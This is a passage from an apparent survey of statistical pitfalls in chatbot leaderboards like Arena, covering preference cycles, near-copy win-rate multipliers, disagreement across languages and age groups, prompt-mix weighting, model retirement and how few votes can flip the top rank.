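Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, had far more data, including 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. They tested whether more flexible statistical models could predict votes better than Bradley–Terry, rather than counting cycles. One of these models gives each chatbot several numbers instead of one score, so it can represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If strong cycles were common, this model should have predicted held-out votes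 (those not used in the fitting) clearly better than Bradley–Terry.

Allowing for cycles made predictions of votes almost no better. Predictions were scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the vote actually cast, averaged over votes. Plain Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had a log loss of about 1.05 nats per vote (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The cycle-capable model and two other flexible models lowered this by at most 0.0002 nats, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were not matched against each other in the data used to fit them.

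In the example with three groups, the wrong predictions worsen the fit by about 58 thousandths of a nat per vote. If cycles of that strength affected only one vote in 300, a model that captured them perfectly would improve the fit by about 0.2 thousandths. The test could still miss cycles that are weak, confined to a few pairs, or too irregular for the flexible model to learn, but its result makes widespread strong cycles unlikely in the pooled votes.

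That supports the idea of a single order, but it doesn't mean that users agree. If 55% of users rank the models A, B, C and 45% rank them C, B, A, the majorities are consistent, but they match only the larger group's ranking.

### Cycles that don't come from disagreement between people

Some reports of circular preferences concern a single judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model compares two answers to the same instruction. They gave the judge answers from three models, two at a time, and checked whether its three verdicts were consistent. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

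GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when the three were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, whether the models were similar or not. Xu and colleagues suspect that this weaker judge often failed to distinguish the better answer, so its verdicts reflected biases such as favoring the answer in one position.

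This is the reverse of the cycle among programmers, translators and novelists, who are each consistent but inconsistent as a group. GPT-4-Turbo's individual verdicts were inconsistent, but its preferences among 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all the instructions. A few appeared when each comparison used a single call with the answers in random order. The weaker failure remained even with both orders. The averaged win rates still didn't fit together as one score per model would require, so the ranking depended on which model served as the fixed opponent for all the others.

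In other studies, the "voters" are tests or metrics. Lanctot and colleagues compared seven prompts for a summarising program on five tasks and counted each task's ranking of the prompts as a vote. Prompt 4 beat prompt 7, prompt 7 beat prompt 5, and prompt 5 beat prompt 4, each by three tasks to two. With only five voters, a single changed result could break the cycle. More importantly, the researchers would have to choose a sixth task, whereas more votes on Arena bring an estimate closer to what its users think. Cycles between tests show that the tests reward different things, but not how often majorities of people contradict each other.

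### Near-copies and their win rates

If cycles are scarce on Arena, the weaker failure is easier to find. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in contests between related models, where an old idea from the study of choice predicts that the odds won't add up. Before examining any votes, they sorted pairs into versions of one model, sizes within one generation, models from one laboratory but different generations, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

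log-odds that i beats j = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1, as in the ordinary formula. If k is above 1, contests of that kind are more one-sided than the scores imply, which the paper calls greater decisiveness. Because k is positive, it affects the size of a win but not which model wins, so this kind of failure can't create a cycle.

| Relationship | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | 95% interval | Same votes, ties as half-wins | 2025 release, ties dropped |
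|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The multiplier applies to log-odds, so its effect on win rates is modest. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller version of the model, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. On the Elo scale, the observed win rate corresponds to a lead of 105 points, compared with 73 for the implied rate.

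The main figures come from 1.14 million decisive votes but only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes, which is why the interval for versions is wide. They also depend on how ties are counted. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Counting each tie as half a win, as the site did in 2023, pulls the win rates between related models toward even and shrinks all three multipliers, though they remain above 1. Treating ties as a separate outcome in the fit gives multipliers of 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. It seems that users often can't choose between two near-copies, but when they do, they favor one more heavily than the scores predict.

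The most obvious alternative explanation is timing. Arena often includes a new model in many comparisons just after its release, when the voters and their prompts may differ from those of other months. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a separate score for every model in every week, which left the multipliers at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, the figure for versions rose to 1.64. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other showed no such effect.

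Arena's 2025 release, which has different models and about a thirteenth as many votes, is consistent with the first release but doesn't strongly confirm its results. All three multipliers are above 1, and chance alone would rarely produce three that differ this much from 1 (p = 0.004). But with the main analysis's minimum of 50 decisive votes per pair, each multiplier is too uncertain on its own to establish an effect for that relationship.

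### The red bus and the blue bus

The prediction about near-copies goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, whose 1960 example used two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers used buses instead. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. According to Luce's choice axiom, which extends the logic of Bradley–Terry to longer menus, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In practice, people who like driving would keep driving, and the buses would share the other half.

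Now suppose the blue bus costs slightly less than the red one. Nearly everyone choosing between the two buses takes the blue one. Few drivers leave their cars for such a small saving, so the blue bus does only slightly better against the car than the red bus does. Someone who compared the two buses only by their results against the car would conclude they were almost equally popular.

For chatbots, the car is a model from another family, and the buses are two versions that share most of their habits. One way to express this mathematically comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A voter's impression of each answer is the model's score plus a random deviation with the same spread σ for every model. If the deviations for two models have a correlation of ρ, their difference has a spread of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The more the models have in common, the more of the randomness cancels, and the more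 reliably the better one wins. Compared with pairs whose correlation is ρ₀, the multiplier is

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If unrelated models have uncorrelated deviations, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions of a model. The correlation is 0.37 between sizes of a model and 0.20 between other models from the same laboratory. Bakshi and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because even unrelated chatbots probably share some training data and methods.

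They also measured how similar the answers were. In the 2025 release, similar wording predicted one-sided votes so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing. In a 2024 release, similar formatting was the best single predictor, and knowing which models were related still improved the prediction. In both releases, similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity in wording or formatting. These are only associations, since being related tends to make models write alike.

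### Different voters can produce the same pattern

One near-copy could also beat another by a larger margin even if voters compare them as they would any other pair. Suppose the old and new versions of a chatbot both write in a chatty style, which half the users love and the other half dislike, while a rival from another company writes plainly. Everyone finds the new version slightly better than the old one, and each user's votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with scores that reflect that user's own taste.

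Suppose the style is worth +2 on the log-odds scale to users who love it and −2 to the others, and the new version's improvement is worth 0.5. The old version and the rival are equal apart from style.

| Contest | Users who love the style | Users who dislike it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version against rival | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| New version against rival | 92% | 18% | 55% |
| New version against old | 62% | 62% | 62% |

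Based on each version's results against the rival, the new version should beat the old one about 55% of the time. It actually wins 62%, because the two versions share a style, so style doesn't affect the choice between them. The small improvement therefore decides more votes than it does against the rival, where style already settles most users' choices. The whole effect comes from differences in voters' preferences, since every individual voter follows the formula.

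Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't separate this explanation from similarity within a single comparison. That would require many votes from the same people on the same prompts, and most Arena prompts receive just one vote. Prompts could also take the place of voters in the example, if two versions were both strong on coding and weak on poetry. They partly tested this by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving every model a separate score in each. The multipliers didn't shrink, but a topic such as coding still contains many kinds of request.

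In a more controlled experiment, four language models judged answers to 200 prompts, sometimes choosing from menus of three. When the third answer came from a near-copy of one model, that model's odds of being chosen over an outsider were about 10% lower than when the third answer came from an unrelated model. This drop, the red-bus effect, averaged about 3% when choices were compared only within the same prompt, and the data didn't rule out zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Differences between prompts therefore probably explain part of the pattern for these judges, but the experiment can't show how human voters decide.

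*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proposes a rival theory based on voters' limited attention. It also gives each pair its own multiplier and finds that Arena votes violate the one-score rule. If telling two answers apart takes effort, votes between similar answers should be closer to random and k should be below 1, but Bakshi and colleagues found k above 1 for near-copies. Limited attention might still help explain why relatives tie so often, if voters who don't notice a difference press "tie" and leave the decisive votes to those who do. That would reconcile the two accounts, although neither set of results establishes it.

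### Small changes to the order, larger ones to the odds

Adding multipliers for related models barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2023–24 votes, the average model moved by 2.2 Elo points and the largest move was 8. No model changed its rank by more than three places, and no two versions or sizes of the same model swapped order. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. A different correction, based on how similar the answers were, moved some models in the 2025 release by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike any other model's.

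The correction improves the estimated odds between related models more. On held-out votes from 2023–24, the plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers roughly halved that error. Most of the improvement in predicting votes, however, came from allowing related models to tie more often. When Bakshi and colleagues fixed the multipliers on the older votes and applied them to the 2025 release, they couldn't establish any improvement in the predicted win rates. There is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than that any particular multiplier will suit future models.

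A laboratory that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one can more simply collect votes between the two. In simulations that take the estimated multipliers as true, the typical error in the win rate is 3 percentage points after about 260 decisive head-to-head votes, and further votes reduce it. If the new version instead meets only unrelated opponents and the laboratory estimates the win rate from the leaderboard scores, an error of about 2.5 points remains no matter how many votes it collects.

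## When groups of voters rank the models differently

Pooled win rates can't show whether different groups of voters prefer different models, so researchers split the votes into groups and fit a ranking to each one. Rankings from small groups differ a lot by chance alone, so a gap between them may not reflect a real difference in preferences.

### How pooling can reverse every group's order

The pooled win rate of model i over model j is an average of the win rates in the separate groups, weighted by how many of the battles each group judged:

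pᵢⱼ = Σ_g (nᵢⱼ(g) / nᵢⱼ) × pᵢⱼ(g)

Here nᵢⱼ(g) is the number of i–j battles that group g judged, and pᵢⱼ(g) is i's win rate in them. If the site draws every pair equally often in every group, a group's weight is the same in every contest. The fit then has the separability property described earlier, so a model that is ahead in every group stays ahead overall.

Weights could correct the earlier example of uneven matching, but they can't correct a more extreme one. Suppose two groups have these opinions of models X and Y when each plays against a third model, Z:

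| Group | X's win rate against Z | Y's win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 32% | 30% |
| Group 2 | 72% | 70% |

X does better than Y against Z in both groups. But suppose X meets Z only while group 1 is voting, and Y meets Z only while group 2 is voting. The site then records a 32% win rate against Z for X and 70% for Y, and the fit puts Y 278 Elo points above X. If both groups had judged both pairs equally often, X would have led by 14 points. Reweighting the votes can't recover group 2's opinion of X, because the site has no votes from group 2 on X.

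An imbalance this extreme is unlikely on a site that chooses pairs of models without regard to who is voting. Milder imbalances can arise when a model is available for only part of the period.

A group can have strong preferences and no effect on the order, even when every pair of models is matched equally often. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models. Among English speakers, the first model wins 80% of its battles with each of the other two, and the second wins 80% against the third. Spanish speakers agree, except that 80% of them prefer the third model to the first, which creates a cycle. All three models have a Borda score of 50% among Spanish speakers, who therefore add the same amount to each model's average. Under Arena's rule, the ranking would follow the English speakers' order even if 99% of voters spoke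 Spanish, although about 79% of all voters would then prefer the third model to the first.

### Splitting Arena's votes by language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for conflicting groups in Arena's 2025 release. They used 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and counted another 19,375 ties as half-wins. They fitted one global ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings by language, language family, task, and combinations of task with language or family. Any group with at least 50 votes got its own ranking, which made 388 in all.

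The leading models' ranks varied widely between language families. The global top five were Grok-4, o3 and three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's rank in a language family differed from its global rank by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model. Grok-4 ranked last of all 52 models for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa.

Grouping votes by task made less difference than grouping them by language. Rankings for coding or creative writing alone had about as narrow a range of scores as the global ranking, and they predicted the votes in their own category no more sharply. Rankings by language had a much wider range and gave higher probabilities to the votes people actually cast. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking mixes groups, divided mainly by language, that are each fairly consistent but conflict with one another. They propose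 replacing it with a small set of rankings.

They also argue that the global ranking is a poor predictor of individual votes. According to their introduction, 72% of decisive votes cancel out because someone else voted the opposite way on the same pair of models. (The figure in their abstract is nearly two thirds.) Only about a tenth of votes went to a model whose chance of winning, based on the global ranking, was 70% or more. They describe even the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities no higher than 53%.

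### What close contests look like without any groups

A high share of cancelled votes is weak evidence that voters form conflicting groups. If the more popular model in a pair wins a share p of the decisive votes, the share that cancels is 2 × (1 − p). A 60–40 result therefore cancels 80% of the votes, whether the voters form two opposed camps or each have the same 60% chance of choosing the more popular model. A cancellation rate of 72% means that the more popular model wins about 64% of the votes on average. Even if voters had no lasting differences and their choices followed the paper's global scores, roughly three quarters of their votes would cancel.

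Confident predictions are rare for a similar reason. A model must lead its opponent by 147 Elo points to have a 70% chance of winning, and few of the 52 models are that far apart. Even if the global scores were exactly right about every pair, they would give the winner a chance of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes, the same share that Moondra and colleagues found.

Moondra and colleagues' figure of 53% comes from a mistake in converting scores to probabilities. On 4 May 2026, about 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website. They converted this gap with a table that uses powers of e, but Elo points are defined with powers of 10, so the correct win probability is 57%. Their own results show that the table doesn't match their fit. The global scores range from 867 to 1144, and the table gives a win probability of only 67% for a gap that wide, yet a tenth of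 the votes reached 70%.

The 50-point gap also comes from a different list of models. In the votes the paper analyses, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, so the first should win about 82% of their battles. Even models separated by a small gap can be statistically distinguishable if there are enough votes. With 1,000 votes on one pair, the 95% interval around a 57% win rate runs from about 54% to 60%.

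### How small groups exaggerate disagreement

The comparison between languages is a more serious argument, but the minimum of 50 votes per group weakens it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free scores, since one model serves as the reference point, so a group of 50 votes has fewer votes than scores to fit. Even if 50 people voted by tossing a coin, their votes would contain few contradictions, because most pairs of models would occur only once, and some set of scores could match all but a few of the votes perfectly.

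Such a fit also spreads the scores very widely, because many models have only one or two battles and the score of a model that wins all of its battles has no upper limit. Moondra and colleagues report that the range of scores within language groups is two orders of magnitude larger than in the global ranking. The global range is 277 points, so a range a hundred times as wide would imply odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 between the best and worst models. No group of people prefers one chatbot to another that consistently, so such a wide range indicates too few votes.

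In some groups, the votes don't connect all the models. Moondra and colleagues mention Italian creative writing, where Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an experimental Amazon model, but no vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still put all four in one order.

They also tested each group's ranking on the votes used to fit it. A small group's ranking will nearly always do well on that test, even when the group has the same preferences as everyone else. To test whether a language needs its own ranking, a researcher would have to set aside some of its votes and check whether the language's ranking predicts them better than the global ranking does.

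Chance could also explain much of the movement between ranks. Suppose voters in a language family cast 1,000 decisive votes, spread evenly over all pairs, and agree exactly with the global scores. Each model has about 38 battles, so its score has a standard error of about 55 points. By a rough calculation from the paper's scores, this noise alone would move the fourth-placed model by six or seven places on average. With 200 votes, it would move by about 13 places. The reported shifts of 5 to 14 places are no larger than chance could produce in groups of these sizes. They are also well short of the 20 or more places that a leading model would move if the family's ranking were unrelated to the global one.

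Grok-4's last place in the Afro-Asiatic languages is especially uncertain. The model came out on 9 July 2025, the same month that LMArena released the data, so users had at most a few weeks to vote on it.

Moondra and colleagues compared language groups with random groups of votes and with groups based on the hour, and both had much narrower ranges of scores. The comparison with random groups would be convincing if they were as small as the language groups, but the paper never gives their size. The comparison with task groups has a similar problem, because there are only ten task categories and one vote can belong to several, so a typical task group is probably far larger than a typical language group. Language may well divide voters more than task does, but these results can't separate that effect from the effect of group size.

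One of the paper's graphs avoids the problem by applying the global ranking, without refitting it, to each language with at least 100 votes. It shows the share of each language's votes in which the ranking gave the winner at least a 55% chance. That share was almost unrelated to how many votes the language had. English accounts for about half the votes behind the global ranking, so if English speakers' preferences were unusual, the ranking should have done worse on the less common languages. This measure is coarse, and languages may still differ in ways unrelated to how many votes they have.

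The groups are uncertain too. The 116 languages include Volapük and Klingon, and at least 50 votes are labelled "Latin", so software may have mislabelled some short prompts. Without user IDs, Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a separate user, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. The 50 votes in a rare language might all come from a few enthusiasts.

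Khalaf and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that languages differ, because they tested their results on votes they had held back. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model overall, but its win rate was clearly lower in some languages than in others. On the held-out votes, spreading the choice over several models raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. If the differences between languages had been just noise, the gain would probably not have appeared in the held-out votes.

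They also measured how often two different groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, had opposite majorities on a pair of models. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because English speakers disagreed with speakers of languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking in other languages than in English, although Claude was stronger overall. But these are the most extreme of many pairs. In the data that Moondra and colleagues used, an average pair has only about 67 decisive votes across all languages, so some majorities will reverse by chance.

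### Ability and taste in different languages

Polish and English speakers may reliably rank the models differently even if they want the same things from a chatbot, because a model may write worse Polish than English. Its maker could end that disagreement by improving its Polish, but this wouldn't remove a difference in taste. Votes can't separate the two explanations, though tests with known answers can measure ability separately from taste.

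In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from sources such as school exams, university courses and driving tests. They tested more than 20 models on the questions, both in the original language and in English translation. In the original languages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages.

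Most of those defeats were narrow. GPT-5.5 beat it by 90.5% to 90.3% in Dutch and by 94.8% to 94.3% in Turkish. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 36 languages.

On the English translations, GPT-5.5 had the highest average but lost first place on 63 of the 91 sets of questions. Poor command of a local language can't explain these losses, because every question was in English. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were almost level in English, at 71.3% and 71.2%, but 2.2 points apart in the original languages. A smaller gap makes it easier for another model to come first on a given set. The number of languages in which the overall winner loses therefore depends on how close the top models are, as well as on how much the languages differ.

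The order of the whole list was much more stable. Romanou and colleagues measured the correlation between each language's ranking and the global one, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.952, but the mean was 0.859 because a few languages had very different orders. The correlation for Oromo, an Ethiopian language, was almost zero. But the best model answered only 27% of the Oromo questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so the Oromo ranking is mostly noise.

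These correlations are high partly because the models' average accuracy ranges from about 35% to 80%, and the weakest models would outscore the strongest in few languages. We can therefore infer little from the correlations about whether the order of ten leading models with similar scores would stay the same across languages.

However, ability does vary by language, and not in the same way for every model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47% on the English translations and 35% in the original languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in the original languages, averaging 80% compared with 71% on the translations. Users with identical tastes would therefore have good reason to favour Gemini more strongly in their own languages than in English. The exams also don't measure everything voters judge, since a model can choose the right answer to a Finnish question and still write awkward Finnish.

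A single language can also include different groups of users. Romanou and colleagues measured how much more accurate the models were in Spanish than in English on questions about local rules, history and customs. This advantage was 2.2 percentage points larger for Costa Rica than the average for Spanish-speaking countries and 4.6 points smaller for Panama, though they had only 40 such questions from Panama.

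### Studies that know who is voting

Researchers can look for differences in taste more directly by keeping the language fixed and recording who the voters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to the rater's pseudonymous ID and detailed profile. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants came from many countries and included census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. They scored 68,371 answers, or about 46 each, far more than the average Arena user's handful of votes. This lets an analyst check whether a person's preferences are stable. The project deliberately included value-laden and culturally controversial prompts, so participants probably disagreed more than they would have over everyday requests.

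Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, has built HUMAINE, a leaderboard with known voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three exchanges, they picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities.

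Prolific chose the pairs separately within each group, favouring those whose outcome was most uncertain. The groups therefore judged different mixes of pairs, which is the kind of imbalance that put Y above X. To guard against it, Petrova and colleagues estimated the groups' preferences within one statistical model instead of pooling the raw votes. They gave each chatbot a general score θ and added adjustments u for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

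score of model i for a voter = θᵢ + (uᵢ,age + uᵢ,ethnicity + uᵢ,politics) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. The method also pulls each adjustment toward zero unless the votes clearly support it, which statisticians call partial pooling. A group with few votes therefore gets a ranking close to everyone else's, whereas fitting a small group separately would exaggerate the differences. Because the method adds up the three adjustments, it would miss a preference found only among, say, young Republicans.

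Age made the most difference. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank:

| Groups defined by | Average change in rank, out of 28 models |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

For comparison, two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so some of these changes are probably noise. But noise should affect all three kinds of group, so the larger change for age is hard to explain as noise. Partial pooling makes this comparison between kinds of group inexact, because it suppresses noise more strongly where the groups seem to agree.

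Age groups also disagreed about which model was best. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth and tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older group in both countries, and first overall after Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census data. They calculated a 95.6% probability that it was the best model on average across the whole population, even though young Americans ranked Magistral Medium first.

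Participants chose their own topics, so these age differences may reflect what younger and older people asked about rather than differences in taste. Older participants also found it harder to choose, declaring an overall tie in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

The same people could also rank the models differently depending on which quality they were judging. Grok-3 was second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Magistral was second for how smoothly it adapted to the conversation and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety, although 65% of the judgments on that last quality were ties. A single vote therefore hides some disagreement within each voter, who has to decide how much each quality matters.

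Khalaf and colleagues reanalysed the HUMAINE votes by ethnic group. As with Arena's language groups, choosing several models instead of one improved the result on held-out votes for the worst-served group. Small average shifts between ethnic groups may therefore still matter when someone chooses a model.

The gap between Arena and Prolific is larger than any of these gaps between age groups. Magistral came last of 52 models in Moondra and colleagues' global fit to the Arena votes, 226 points behind Grok-4, so Grok-4 should win about 79% of battles between them. Among Prolific's participants, the two models had closely overlapping scores just below the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both sites. Prolific's users were paid, lived in two countries and held longer conversations, mostly to look up information. The sites may also have run Magistral with different settings.

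## How the mix of prompts and voters sets the order

Arena's overall ranking is a weighted vote over tasks and languages. If a quarter of the battles involve code, coding has a quarter of the weight, and if more Russian speakers visit the site, Russian gains weight. These weights depend on who visits the site, what they type and how often they vote, rather than on a decision by anyone at Arena.

### The point at which two models change places

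Suppose model A wins 60% of its coding battles against model B and 45% of their battles on everything else. If coding makes up a share w of the prompts, A's overall win rate is

0.60w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.15w

A's overall win rate against B is above 50% only if w, the share of coding prompts, is more than one third. When coding is 30% of prompts, B leads by about 3 Elo points. At 40%, A leads by 7, even though the models and everyone's opinions of them are the same.

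For any two tasks, let p₁ and p₂ be A's win rates against B, and let w be the first task's share of the prompts. If A wins the first task and loses the second, it leads overall when

w > (½ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

If A wins both tasks, no mix can put B ahead, because the average of two numbers above ½ is also above ½.

On a longer list, the scores follow Borda scores when all pairs have equal weight, so the relevant margins are differences in Borda score. Let dₖ be A's Borda score minus B's on task k, and wₖ that task's share of the prompts. A ranks above B when

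Σₖ wₖ dₖ > 0

A change in the mix can reverse the order only if A is ahead on some tasks and behind on others. A model that wins the direct contest on every task can still be behind, because its Borda score can be lower, as C's was among the five voters.

In the formula, a task's influence depends on the size of its margin as well as its share of prompts. A 20-point margin on 10% of prompts cancels a 5-point margin the other way on 40%. If ties count as half-wins, a task where users often vote "tie" tends to have small margins, so it may hardly affect the order even if it is common.

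### Who votes, and on what

Of the conversations LMSYS had collected votes on by January 2024, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6.2% by January 2025. The new leaderboard may have attracted Chinese speakers, whose votes then also counted in the overall ranking.

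Changes of this size can reverse a close contest. A model that won 54% of its English battles with a rival and 44% of the rest would win a majority overall only if English made up more than 60% of the prompts. It would win 51.6% of all battles with the April 2023 mix and 49.7% with the January 2025 mix.

The pages for the released data give less detail on tasks than on languages, but some uses clearly have very little weight. Requests about SQL, the standard language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of prompts, according to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Singh and colleagues report that mathematics, coding and longer conversations have grown as a share of the total. They also note that the 2023 release has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, the site cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, so someone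 choosing a chatbot to summarise long contracts would have found almost no relevant votes.

Many prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, had a record of 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank this record by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

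Arena trims repeats of the most common prompts. This stops a popular riddle, or one person pasting the same question all day, from having a large effect on the ranking. But a thousand people who ask the same question may all need the answer. By trimming their votes, Arena gives more weight to the variety of requests than to how often people make them.

### Which models meet which prompts

The formula uses the same task shares for every model, which is correct only if every model receives the same mix of prompts. If a site's mix changes after a model is retired, that model has votes only on prompts from the earlier mix.

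Singh and colleagues simulated a model's retirement using four models and two tasks. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. When they removed D after the first 1,000 battles, B and C ranked higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models stayed. The simulation shows that retiring a model can reorder the others, but because the researchers invented the win rates, it doesn't show how often this happens on Arena. The ranking with all four models present, which they describe as the true one, also depends on a particular mix of tasks, here two equal periods with different main tasks.

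However, retirement is common. By spring 2025, Arena had almost stopped entering 205 of the study's 243 public models in battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Officially or in practice, it had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight models, whose makers let others download them.

Active models didn't appear equally often either. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Cohere has a stake in this question because its models compete on Arena, and the study began after its researchers noticed that one of them was getting few battles.

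Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. The largest laboratories often have several of the best models. Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly. It objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. Counting both gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

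Arena uses inverse-probability weights, so extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't in themselves raise it. Retiring models is the more serious problem for the ranking, because the weights can't replace missing votes.

### How thin the lead at the top can be

A change in the mix only has to outweigh the existing lead to change the order, and that lead may be tiny. Huang and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the leader. Their method estimates how far each vote shifts the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. The refit confirms each reversal, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

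The two leaders were successive preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes the scores more when the result is further from the predicted chance. Losing a battle that the model had a 95% chance of winning has almost twice the effect of losing an even one. Removing three votes was enough to swap the fifth and sixth models.

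Huang and colleagues also tested ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow several models to share first place. Removing 29 deliberately chosen votes, or 0.05%, was enough to change the set of models in first place. Removing votes at random had much less effect. When they removed 1% of votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

Sports rankings can also depend on very few results. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games (0.016%) changed the top team. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and better questions may explain the difference. MT-bench also has only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

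A small change in the mix can also change which model ranks first. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 percentage points in Borda score, and its lead is 5 points larger on coding than on other tasks. If coding's share of prompts fell by just over 2 percentage points, B would rank above A.

### Separate boards

Arena also fits separate rankings to particular kinds of prompt, such as mathematics, coding or Chinese. Each of these rankings gives every other kind of prompt zero weight. This suits a reader who knows what they need a chatbot for, but the mix within the category still depends on the site's users. A coding ranking combines requests for web pages with requests for database queries, and a model may be good at only one of these tasks.

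Some boards are more selective about which prompts count. Hard Prompts ranks models only on demanding requests, so everyday questions don't affect the ranking. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper about a smaller voting site that does the same, Arena also keeps battles with web search off its text leaderboard and ranks them separately. The stated reason is that answers with search results and citations differ in style from ordinary chat. With separate rankings, no one has to decide how much search should count in an overall ranking.

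Building a board for a profession also means choosing whether to select votes by prompt or by voter. The category tags in Arena's released data describe prompts. A medical board based on such tags would include votes from patients asking about their symptoms as well as from doctors, and the two groups may want different answers.

Narrow leaderboards also need many votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that the site would need about a million votes in total to get that many. A ranking for one type of SQL query would take even longer.

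### Style control

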